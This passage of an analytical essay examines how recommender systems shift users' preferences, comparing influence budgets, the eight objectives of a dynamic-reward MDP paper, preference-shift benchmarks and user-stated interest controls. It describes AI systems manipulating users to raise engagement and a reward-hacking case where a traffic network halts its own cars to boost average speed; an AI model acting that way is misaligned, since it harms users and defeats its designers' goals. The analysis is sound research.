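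They write a person's preferences at time t as θ_t and compare the proposed policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d is some measure of distance, and the two expressions inside it are the average preferences under each policy. The system may then do whatever it likes as long as

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B is the total influence budget, and δ_max limits the difference at any one time. If Nadia's interest in cooking would be 5 under the baseline and 7 under the recommender, the difference Δ is 2. If that difference lasts ten weeks and the system checks it weekly, the total is 20 points of the budget.

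A large enough gain in engagement can justify any shift under a penalty, but not one that exceeds a fixed limit. Shifts within the limit aren't penalized, however, so a system that benefits from influencing people may shift their preferences right up to it. In many optimization problems, some penalty gives the same result as a given limit, and in those cases the practical difference is mostly in what designers have to decide. A limit on how far people's preferences may shift is probably easier to explain to a regulator than a penalty weight of one third.

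Kanwal and Tran's distance cannot be negative, so unlike D it gives no bonus when people come to like their recommendations less. The second constraint, however, is supposed to limit how quickly preferences change, but it only limits the size of the gap from the baseline. If δ_max is 2, the recommender may move Nadia from 5 to 7 overnight. To limit the speed, designers would have to restrict the change in Δ from one step to the next.

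The total budget depends heavily on the length of the period. Any permanent shift, however small, will eventually exceed it, because the difference counts again at every step. A shift near the end of the period uses much less of the budget than the same shift at the beginning, even though it may last just as long in the person's life.

Comparing averages can also hide large changes. If a recommender makes half of a group more left-wing and the other half equally more right-wing, the group's average stays the same, so Δ is zero even though everyone in the group has changed. Designers could avoid this by measuring the distance for each person separately, or by comparing the whole distribution of preferences.

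Kanwal and Tran leave open how to choose the baseline, the distance and the limits, and they report no experiments. They suggest that the baseline could depend on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor's influence rather than no intervention. They also acknowledge that limiting departures from a no-intervention baseline is a poor rule when people's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction, because helping someone may then require changing what they want.

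A budget near zero would allow almost nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines a similar constraint, which requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system. Under that constraint, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. A larger budget would permit useful recommendations but also some manipulation, because it limits how far preferences move and not in which direction.

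## Which preferences should judge the outcome

A penalty or a budget can limit how far a recommender shifts people's preferences, but someone still has to decide which preferences to judge the change by. The newspaper reader who could come to love either sensational stories or dry reporting has several sets of preferences, and which feed served her better depends on which set is used. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models such cases formally and compares eight possible standards. Each standard fails in some cases, by encouraging influence that seems harmful or by ruling out nearly all influence.

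### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual description of a problem for reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A *dynamic reward MDP* (DR-MDP) has a family of reward functions, R_θ, with one for each mental state θ (theta) that the person could be in. Its transition rule,

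T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

gives the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in mental state θ, leads to state s′ and mental state θ′. An action can therefore change the world, the person, or both.

θ covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person would score a step. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because she is full may count as having a new reward function. The researchers find this odd, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate such factors from preferences.

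In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back into his original self. These are his scores for each action:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row. He scores the first time at −100, because he still has his initial preferences, and the next two at +100 each. The total is +100 by his preferences at each moment, −300 by his initial preferences and +300 by his final ones. If the system does nothing three times, the total is +30 by all three standards.

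A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original self never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while his believing self always wants to see them, even if he stops believing.

Even if we treated θ as part of the state and wrote a single reward function that covers both Bobs, we would still have to decide whose score to enter for each step.

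We can't make that decision from the numbers alone. In another example, Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she does, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but nudging Diana seems much easier to defend than converting Bob. A rule based only on the scores and how actions change people has to treat the two cases alike.

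These are the eight standards, with the best policy for Bob over three steps if he starts out as his original self:

| Objective | What the system aims for | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The highest total, scoring each step by his preferences at that step | Converts him |
| Final | The highest total by the preferences he ends up with | Converts him |
| Initial | The highest total by the preferences he starts with | Nothing |
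| Natural-shift | The highest total by the preferences he would have had at each step if the system had done nothing | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | The highest real-time total among policies that leave his preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Nothing |
| Myopic | The highest score for the next step alone, by his current preferences | Nothing |
| Privileged | The highest total by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
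| ParetoUD | A policy that every set of preferences he could have rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one set without making another worse off | Nothing |

Most of these leave Bob alone, which is probably what we want. Other examples cause them more trouble.

### Scoring each moment as it happens

The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time roughly optimize this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

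Some philosophers defend a similar idea for people choosing their own lives. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count. So if she would be mildly unhappy married and miserable single, she should presumably marry, even though she will then wish she hadn't.

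In Bob's case, this seems to favour converting him, since he would enjoy life as a conspiracy theorist more than he enjoys his present life. That may be hard to accept, partly because Bob isn't the one choosing. A company that earns money from his approval has a reason to make him easier to please, whereas someone deciding whether to marry has no such reason to change herself.

A defender of the real-time objective could reply that if original Bob is really horrified by the prospect of years as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step far below −100. The researchers answer that the believer could then raise his own scores, and the two Bobs could keep giving more extreme scores forever. This is a good objection if the scores are reports or clicks, but it is weaker if they measure how well Bob's life is going on a common scale, because neither Bob could then change them at will.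 The dispute therefore depends on whether we can compare scores from before and after a person changes, and we have little reason to think a log of clicks lets us do that.

The appendix of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a stranger example. A person initially scores the system doing nothing at 5 and influencing her at 0. After she is influenced, those scores rise to 25 and 20. In both states, she prefers by 5 points that the system do nothing. But over two steps, influencing her and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25, while doing nothing twice scores 5 + 5 = 10. The real-time objective therefore recommends influencing her, which she opposes both before and after it happens.

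If the higher scores mean that she is happier, this might still be good for her. But she may only have become a more generous rater, and a system trained on ratings would be rewarded just as much for that.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Under the real-time objective, whether the system converts Bob depends on how many steps ahead it plans. Over H steps, converting him scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing scores 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 versus 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 versus 30).

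A theorem in the paper generalizes this to cases with two possible reward functions, a finite number of states and no randomness, where the change in the person is permanent. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he changes back when the system stops. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without causing it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes the real-time total will change the person.

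As with the simulated left-wing user who saw right-wing posts first, the reason is that the loss comes early and the gain grows with every later step. If changing a user loses 1,000 points and makes each later recommendation worth 0.1 points more, the gain makes up for the loss after 10,000 recommendations. Someone who watches 200 short videos a day would reach that in fifty days.

However, the theorem applies when later rewards count as much as immediate ones, but recommenders often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, an extra 0.1 points per step forever is worth at most 0.1/0.001 = 100 points now, too little to make up for a loss of 1,000 points. Discounting therefore protects users from changes that bring small benefits at a large loss, but not from changes that bring them at a small loss.

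Long horizons can reward a recommender for influencing users. A myopic objective reduces this risk, because a system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a ten-step plan to influence them. But some kinds of influence work immediately, and a short horizon can then leave out the harm they do later.

In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline brings a higher reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose she initially values a clickbait item at 7 and ordinary news at 5. After any clickbait, she permanently values clickbait at 1 and news at 2. A myopic system shows clickbait first because 7 is more than 5. Over ten steps, showing clickbait once and then switching to news scores 7 + 9 × 2 = 25, while ten news items score 50. A system that plans ten steps ahead would show nine news items and finish with clickbait, for a total of 52. If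 it made a new ten-step plan at every step, it would never reach the last step of a plan and would keep showing news.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and the paper reports that this worked. But a longer horizon might also lead a system to learn to make people addicted. There may be no safe length even for a single kind of influence. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, a losing strategy with two to five, and a winning one with six to fifteen. From sixteen steps onward, it is a losing strategy again because its benefits have worn off.

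It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers keep retraining the predictor on the resulting sessions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that this procedure alternates between the two steps of a standard reinforcement learning method. Retraining estimates the long-term value of each choice under the current policy, and picking the highest prediction improves the policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will eventually behave as if it had planned the whole session. Real predictions are noisier, and users and videos keep changing, so a real recommender may never reach that point. Still, its effective horizon is probably closer to a session than to a single video.

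### The first self and the last

The argument for the final objective is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. A student may hate a difficult course and later be glad she took it. Surveying a feed's users at the end of the month applies roughly this standard, as does training a chatbot on ratings people give after reading its answers.

The final objective gives the system even more reason to influence Bob than the real-time one does. It ignores his original preferences, so converting him carries no penalty. Even with one step, conversion scores +100 and doing nothing scores +10. The argument from hindsight assumes that people's later judgement is better, but a system that benefits from that judgement may have made it worse.

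The initial objective judges outcomes by the preferences Bob had when the system learned them, so the system gains nothing by turning him into a conspiracy theorist if he wasn't one then. But if he already was, the best policy by those preferences is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If something else then changed his mind, the system would try to convert him back.

The paper calls this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, since each time the system would find a conspiracy theorist who wants to remain one. In a less extreme case, a therapy chatbot learns that a user approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought and encourages them, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

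A system can also destroy someone's initial preferences by following them. The paper adapts an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. The assistant should make him a poet and keep him one if it judges by his initial preferences. But each step he spends as a poet scores −10 by the preferences he has then, so his total score by that standard falls the longer he remains one.

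The final objective goes wrong here in another way. Its best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop. Once he stops, he longs to be a poet again, so he approves of all the years of writing that he hated.

These two objectives resemble positions in an older debate about rational choice. According to the self-interest theory, a person should do what is best for her over her whole life. According to the present-aim theory, she should do what best serves the aims she has now. *Parfit's P*, an essay on the book, reports that Parfit thought the self-interest theory had been dominant for over two thousand years, and that he argued for replacing it with a "critical" version of the present-aim theory, which allows criticism of the aims themselves. He thought the self-interest theory was open to attack because its proponents treat the difference between two people as extremely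 important, but the difference between a person now and the same person later as unimportant.

If Parfit is right, we can't assume that whatever pleases the later Bob benefits the original one. But the present-aim theory isn't quite the same as the initial objective, because a person's present aims change as she changes. An assistant that always followed Derek's current aims would encourage him to write, stop when he came to hate it, and start again when he missed it. That seems better than forcing him to continue, but it hardly seems a good way to help him. Such an assistant also wouldn't free Bob from lock-in, because a conspiracy theorist's present aim is to see more conspiracy theories.

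### Preferences without the system

The natural-shift objective uses the preferences a person would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues included these preferences as one of the baselines in a penalty they tested on simulated users. If a therapy user would have outgrown his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot has to serve the person he would have become. This avoids some lock-in, but it doesn't help Derek. Left alone, he would keep dreaming of poetry, so under this objective too, the assistant should make him a poet.

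The constrained real-time objective prevents this by ruling out any policy that changes how preferences develop. As a result, Derek remains an unfulfilled dreamer and Diana stays on the couch. The constraint would also prevent a language-learning app from making anyone fonder of French.

Both objectives also depend on what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, the researchers treat ordinary news as the default, since a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show it. They acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the user would naturally become disillusioned, and the constrained objective would require the system to disillusion her too.

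### Choosing the right self, or mixing several

In Bob's case, most of us would side with his original self. The privileged objective lets a designer do this by choosing one set of preferences to score everything, even preferences the person has never had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, proposed using what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody can interview such a person, so the designer has to guess. Even the right choice may not protect the chosen preferences, as with Derek's ambition.

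We might at least be able to rule out some preferences. An *adaptive preference* is one that a person forms in response to the options available to her, as when the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster argued in 1983 that such preferences are not autonomous, and *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) reports that several others have since taken a similar view. This matters for recommenders because a feed is also a limited set of options. If documentaries disappear from Nadia's feed and she stops wanting them, her contentment is poor evidence that the feed serves her well.

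But a rule against adaptive preferences would exclude too much. Someone who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to love coaching has adapted to her options, and we wouldn't dismiss her love of coaching for that reason. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes them from irrational ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. This test seems right for the coach but is less helpful with Bob, who may reflect at length and conclude that he was a fool before he learned the truth.

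We could combine the preferences of several selves instead of picking one self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) rejects the idea that each person has one true set of values. Some choices, such as whether to adopt a child, can change what a person values. Pettigrew proposes choosing as if one were a group made up of one's different selves, with a weight for each.

In Bob's case, if the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, his original self scores this at −300 and the believer he becomes scores it at +300. If the system does nothing, Bob has only one self, who scores it at 30. With equal weights, showing him the theories scores 0, so the system should leave him alone. But if the original Bob's weight falls below 45 percent, converting him scores higher than doing nothing.

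The verdict therefore depends on the weights, and some natural choices favour the system. For example, we might weight each self by how long Bob spends as that person. The original Bob exists for one of the three steps, so converting him scores (−300 + 2 × 300)/3 = 100, the same as under the real-time objective. Under this weighting, the system can reduce the original Bob's weight by keeping him a believer for longer.

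A designer could give less weight to selves that a system has produced by manipulation. But the designer would then have to say which changes are manipulative, and Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if the person reconsiders the weights at every decision.

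Like the real-time objective, weighting also requires the selves' scores to be comparable. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises a more basic difficulty. Judging a life by preferences requires a stable standard of well-being, but the preferences that set the standard change. Weights can combine these preferences into a single number, but that number may not measure how well the person's life is going.

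### Changes that every self would accept

ParetoUD doesn't weight the user's possible selves or compare one self's scores with another's. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, the requirement that no possible self rates the policy below doing nothing.

The example that suits ParetoUD best is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom the system can persuade to choose either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. Both careers therefore pass ParetoUD's test. It doesn't rank one above the other, and perhaps no ranking is needed.

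The selves usually agree less. Any one of them can veto a policy, even a self that the person would hate to become. Converting Bob fails the test because the original Bob objects, and nudging Diana fails because the tired Diana objects. If the system could turn a user into someone who objects to cooking videos on principle, that self could veto cooking videos for all her other possible selves. The researchers say that when no action passes, this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. That is reasonable for a system designed to change people's politics, but on a video app, where nearly every action influences someone, the test would probably rule out much of what users want.

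A less demanding test is to ask people whether they endorse the change. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This respects people's own judgement, but the change in Bob easily passes the test once he is a believer. Richard Pettigrew therefore suggested in 2022 that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. ParetoUD extends this condition to policies with many steps.

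Asking people both before and after their preferences change settles some cases. Bob would refuse beforehand, and Derek would agree but later regret it. The researcher who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them would agree beforehand and presumably still be pleased afterwards, so a recommender could help with that. Diana's case is harder because she refuses the nudges when tired and is grateful for them later. She could agree to them in advance on a day when she has energy, but relying on that agreement means deciding that her preferences when energetic can override her preferences when tired.

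The DR-MDP makes such agreements hard to express because its reward functions score what the system does, not changes from one reward function to another. Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories, but he has no direct way to say that he wouldn't mind reading about them as long as they didn't change him. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that letting people score the changes themselves could help show which influence is legitimate.

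Endorsement may also fail to give a unique answer. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein accept that their criterion can be indeterminate for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with the outcome either way. The newspaper reader is a small example, since after a month of either feed she would be glad to have had it.

A more serious problem is that the system can induce the endorsement itself. Asking the reader beforehand offers some protection, but less if the recommender changes her preferences in small steps. Suppose it raises her taste for sensational stories by a tenth of a point every day. Each day she may be content with yesterday's change and willing to accept tomorrow's, even if her original self would have refused the total change. To catch this, the company has to describe the likely result of the whole policy and ask her before it begins. Even then,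 ten years on other feeds may have shaped her answer.

It would also help if the company told users who haven't had the new recommender how it tends to change people, and asked whether they would want that. The company could tell users who have had it how their tastes changed and what the company gained, and ask whether they still approve. If Bob stops approving when he learns that the system showed him conspiracy theories because believers click more, his endorsement depended on not knowing this. If he still approves, that is some evidence in favour of the change, but not much, since a conspiracy theorist may refuse to believe the explanation.

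## Measuring the gap when the true objective moves

A fixed-reward testbed can measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective only if there is one true objective. If the user's preferences change, the same feed can have several gaps, and researchers need different kinds of studies to measure them.

### Reading off the difference

In a fixed-reward testbed, researchers write down a true reward, train a system on a proxy for it, and score the system by the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using an Atari game and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control. In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled some of the cars. The true reward depended on how long people's journeys took, but the researchers trained the network to increase average speed. Larger networks learned to keep some of their own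 cars still, which let the human drivers go faster. This raised the average speed but made the average journey take much longer.

Pan and colleagues found that more capable systems, such as those with larger networks or more training, often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Sometimes the true reward fell sharply once a system passed a certain level of capability. They could detect this because they had written the true reward themselves.

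Researchers still define the gap in this way. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes it as

Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a)

where R̂ is the proxy reward for taking action a in situation s, and R* is the true reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise compares the proxy with a single true objective, which represents what the developers actually want.

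The same R* is used to score every policy at every time. That is reasonable for traffic, because the simulated drivers' dislike of queues never changes. If they came to enjoy queues, we would have to decide whether to score a long queue by what drivers wanted before they joined it or by what they want now. A feed can change what its users want, so scoring one requires the same decision.

### Three gaps for one feed

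Suppose, in an invented example, that a user initially values news at 6 points per item and short clips at 2. After months of clips, she values news at 3 and clips at 7. Without the feed, she would have ended up at 5 and 3. The feed now shows her ten clips, and we want to know how far they fall short of the best ten items it could have shown:

gap = value of the best ten items − value of the ten items shown

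We have to calculate both values from the same preferences, and there are three sets to choose from:

| Reference preferences | News | Clips | Value of ten clips | Value of the best ten items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Final | 3 | 7 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Without the feed | 5 | 3 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The difference between proxy and true reward has the same problem. If watch time gives each clip a score of 8 on the same scale, it overestimates the clip's value by 6, 1 or 5 points.

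These numbers measure three different quantities, so more data would not make them agree. There are several ways to combine them. The average gap is smallest if the feed shows ten news items, which gives gaps of 0, 40 and 0. If we instead want to keep the largest gap as small as possible, the feed should show five of each, which gives gaps of 20, 20 and 10.

Some comparisons come out the same whichever preferences we use. Suppose the feed could also show documentaries, which she values at 5 initially and at 6 after the months of clips, and would have valued at 4.5 without the feed. Ten documentaries have gaps of 10, 10 and 5, so they beat the even mix of news and clips by all three standards. But they don't beat ten clips by her final preferences, and most interesting comparisons will probably also depend on which preferences we use. Comparing whole policies adds more gaps, because months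 of documentaries would have left her with another set of final preferences.

### The cost of living when tastes change

Economists have a similar problem with price indices. A cost-of-living index measures how much more money someone needs this year to be as well off as they were last year. If their tastes have changed, it is unclear what "as well off" means.

Fisher and Shell addressed this problem for the cost of living in *Taste and Quality Change in the Pure Theory of the True Cost-of-Living Index* (1968). Economists infer preferences from choices. Choices show which of two baskets of goods someone prefers, but not whether she enjoys this year's basket more than she enjoyed last year's, when her tastes were different. Fisher and Shell therefore hold tastes fixed. They ask how much money someone with today's tastes would need at today's prices to be as well off as she would have been,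 with the same tastes, on last year's income at last year's prices.

Suppose someone used to spend 20 percent of her drinks budget on coffee and the rest on tea, and now spends 80 percent on coffee. The price of coffee has doubled and the price of tea has stayed the same. If people with given tastes always divide their budget in the same proportions (the Cobb-Douglas model), the cost of living rises by a factor of 2 to the power of coffee's share. The rise is 15 percent by her old tastes (2^0.2 = 1.15) and 74 percent by her new tastes (2^0.8 = 1.74). Both answers are correct, and prices alone don't determine which to use. Fisher and Shell favoured today's tastes, since those are the ones the person now has.

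Later economists have refined the calculation, but they still need an assumption of this kind. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, compare budgets while holding one set of preferences fixed. Redding and Weinstein (2020), in *Measuring Aggregate Price Indices with Taste Shocks*, let tastes for individual products change within the index, but assume that the changes average out across products. That rules out a shopper who starts to get more satisfaction from every product. This may be reasonable for groceries, but a recommender's users could become easier to please in general, and the assumption would hide that change.

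The economists' method works well for recommenders because it gives each gap a clear meaning without comparing one self's enjoyment with another's. Their preference for today's tastes is less suitable, because a recommender can make people fond of whatever it shows, while a statistical office can't make people fond of whatever has become cheap. If a recommender did this, today's tastes would give it a gap of 0, as they do for the ten clips.

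### Patients who change their standards

Health researchers have to deal with changes in how people answer, as well as in what they want. A patient may rate her quality of life at 6 out of 10 both before treatment and a year later, although she can now climb stairs that she couldn't before. Researchers call this a *response shift*. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) distinguishes three forms. The patient may have changed what she means by a 6 (recalibration), which parts of life matter most to her (reprioritization), or what she understands by quality of life (reconceptualization).

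All three could have happened to the user in the invented example. She may have become a more generous rater, she may care more about being amused and less about being informed, or she may have a new idea of what a feed is for. Generosity alone can't explain her answers, because her rating of news fell while her rating of clips rose. If both had risen, we couldn't have ruled out that explanation.

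In a common check called the *then-test*, researchers ask the patient at the end of the study to rate her earlier condition again. If she originally rated herself 6 both times but now gives her earlier condition a 4, she seems to have improved by 2 points. She is judging both conditions by her current standard, but she has to rely on memory for the earlier one. People often infer how they felt from how they feel now and what they think the treatment should have done. Likewise, a user who believes her feed has improved may remember the old one as worse than she found it at the time.

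Another check does not rely on users' memory. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) have people rate short descriptions of fictional people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. A platform could describe a man who wants local news and gets it in nine out of ten recommendations, and ask users how well his feed serves him. If a user rates it 6 in January and 8 in June, her use of the scale has probably changed, because the description is the same. This assumes that she understands the description the same way both times.

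Neither check shows whether researchers should correct for the shift. If a patient used to care most about running and now cares most about her grandchildren, a researcher could treat the change as a distortion to remove or as part of a good recovery, depending on whether the aim is to measure her physical condition or how well her life is going. For a recommender, recalibration seems safe to remove because it only changes how people use the rating scale. A change in priorities may be what researchers want to measure.

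### Which study supplies which preferences

Each set of reference preferences requires its own data:

| Design | What it supplies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Survey before exposure | Initial preferences | Earlier feeds may have shaped them |
| Survey of an unexposed control group at the end | Average preferences without the feed | The control group sees something else instead |
| Survey at the end of exposure | Final preferences | The answers may reflect a passing mood |
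| Switching the feed on for some people and off for others | Preferences after a switch in each direction | The two groups may differ from the start |
| Delayed questions after the feed stops | The part of the shift that lasts | People drop out or find similar feeds elsewhere |

In the invented example, a January survey would find that users value news at 6 and clips at 2. The platform would then randomly assign users to the clip-heavy feed or an alternative feed, and survey everyone again in June. If the clip-heavy group averaged 3 for news and 7 for clips, and the control group averaged 5 for news and 3 for clips, the clip-heavy feed lowered the value of news by 2 points and raised the value of clips by 4. The control group's change from January to June is the natural shift, to the extent that the alternative feed approximates having no feed.

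The platform should ask everyone about the same fixed set of items, because a recommender that keeps learning changes what people click on even if their tastes stay the same. It also needs to calculate the gap for each person before averaging. Suppose half of the control group values news at 7 and clips at 1, and the other half values them at 3 and 5. The averages are still 5 and 3, which give a gap of 20 for ten clips. But the gap is 60 for the first half (70 − 10) and 0 for the second, so the average gap is 30. Using average preferences underestimates the average gap whenever people disagree about what is best, and never overestimates it.

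The control group shows what would have happened to users on average, but not to any one user. If a user gave survey answers of 6 and 2 in January, the platform could compare her with control users who gave similar answers, but some of them will have changed in ways she would not have.

Switching a feed's algorithm on for some users and off for others tests whether people who leave the feed can stand in for people who never had it. On X, turning the algorithm on shifted political views but turning it off did not shift them back, so people who leave apparently can't stand in. A platform that estimated natural preferences by taking the feed away from existing users might therefore wrongly conclude that the feed had changed nothing.

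A fourth standard can come from asking users about their preferences some time after the feed is gone. Suppose the platform removes the clip-heavy feed in June and finds in September that its former users value news at 5 and clips at 4. By this standard, ten clips have a gap of 10. The standard is attractive because it leaves out any effects that depended on daily exposure. But the September preferences were still shaped partly by the feed, and people may not welcome a shift that lasts.

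None of these designs directly supplies the preferences a user would have on reflection, after learning how the feed tends to change people.

### A benchmark that keeps the first standard

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, propose a benchmark that compares recommenders on simulated users, some of whom change their preferences. First, each user sees every item on its own, and her chance of clicking on it is taken as her initial preference. The items she is most likely to click on are her initial favourites. The recommender then learns from data on these users and makes recommendations to them. The benchmark reports how often they click and what share of their clicks goes to initial favourites. For example, if a user's chances of clicking on three items are 50, 90 and 40 percent, and only the second is an initial favourite, that share is 0.9/1.8, or half.

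One experiment shows how the order of a list can influence choices. Simulated travellers choose between a fast but expensive option, which is their favourite, and a slow but cheap one. A third option, slower and more expensive than the cheap one, is a *decoy* that makes the cheap one look good by comparison. Placing the cheap option and the decoy at the top raised the click rate from 25.6 to 26.4 percent, but cut the favourite's share of clicks from 50 to 24 percent. The travellers' tastes don't change, so this is a fixed-reward test, and their initial preferences are a sensible standard.

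In other experiments, the users' preferences change from round to round. The benchmark then also measures preference shift, by comparing each user's ranked list of favourites with her initial list. A score of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. These are some of the results for users modelled on data from the games company NetEase:

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
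|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks items by initial preferences | 43.8% | 100.0% | 0.65 |
| Neural network that ignores recent clicks | 46.4% | 69.7% | 0.76 |
| Neural network that uses recent clicks | 48.6% | 63.7% | 0.77 |
| Reinforcement learning that maximizes clicks | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.77 |

The last recommender gets more clicks than the first, but a much smaller share of them goes to what users initially liked. The click rate alone would not have revealed this. The shift scores are harder to interpret. Even the recommender that always follows users' initial preferences scores 0.65, so most of the click-maximizer's 0.77 is not due to maximizing clicks. Zhu and colleagues subtract the 0.65 in one of their comparisons, which leaves 0.12. This is better, but the recommender used as the baseline also influences its users. The benchmark has no users without recommendations, so it can't measure how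 preferences would have developed without them.

The share of clicks on favourites also uses only initial preferences. In the invented example, it would correspond to the gap of 40 and ignore the gaps of 0 and 20. If someone discovered samba through a recommender and still loved it years later, each play would count as evidence of manipulation. The shift score has a different weakness. It compares rankings, not values, so it can rise a lot when two items that a user likes almost equally swap places at the top of her list.

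For single lists, the benchmark combines its measures into a manipulation score, which starts at 1. The score rises if fewer of the clicks go to favourites than under an unbiased ranking, and if the list gets more clicks. Because the formula adds the two parts, a recommender can get a high score just by being bad at finding favourites. In an experiment with web search data, the recommender LambdaFM scored 1.154 and SetRank scored 1.138, although LambdaFM got slightly fewer clicks. Zhu and colleagues note from LambdaFM's results that going against users' preferences is not always effective manipulation.

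They also conclude that recommenders can manipulate real users, but the "real" users in the study are neural networks trained on click logs. For web search, initial preferences are defined by the network's response to a page with one result. The network was trained on pages with ten results, so that response is probably an extrapolation. The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), states the main conclusion more carefully, saying that a high click rate does not necessarily mean that a recommender understands users' initial preferences. The benchmark supports that claim well, but it is weak evidence about how much deployed recommenders shift anyone's preferences.

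### Users who write down what they want

Platforms have recently started to let users describe their preferences in their own words. On 13 October 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Threads accepts requests that last three days (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*). Such controls could provide a standard that doesn't depend on clicks, which matters because people often engage with posts they do not endorse (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*).

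In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) found that when there was little past behaviour to learn from, written profiles predicted preferences much better than a standard method based on that behaviour. The profiles remained competitive as histories grew, and combining the two worked best. But a profile that helps predict what someone will choose is not necessarily the right standard for judging what the recommender showed her.

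Meta's system, described in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), is the best documented. It turns a user's activity into a list of interests that she can read and edit on Instagram, and her edits override anything it later infers. When 393 users checked 7,261 of the listed interests, they rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29 percent reflected passing interests. So roughly one listed interest in twenty was a topic that people had watched but did not care about. The share may be higher among the interests the system infers but does not list, because it lists only those with the strongest support.

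The edits change what people see. On average, users got a matching video for 79.6 percent of their new interests on the day they added them. In a randomized experiment, the parts of the system that act on these additions raised same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

The requests improved the feed when measured by likes but made it worse when measured by viewing time. Users who had added interests liked 11.55 percent of the videos that matched them and 9.90 percent of their other recommendations. But they spent 10 percent less time on the matching videos, and the share they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher. This may reflect the familiar difference between what people want to watch and what holds their attention, or the system may know less about a new interest and choose worse videos for it. The data can't separate these explanations because Guo and colleagues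 compared different videos shown to the same group of users, not randomly assigned feeds.

When requests and behaviour disagree, the ranking formula has to favour one of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose

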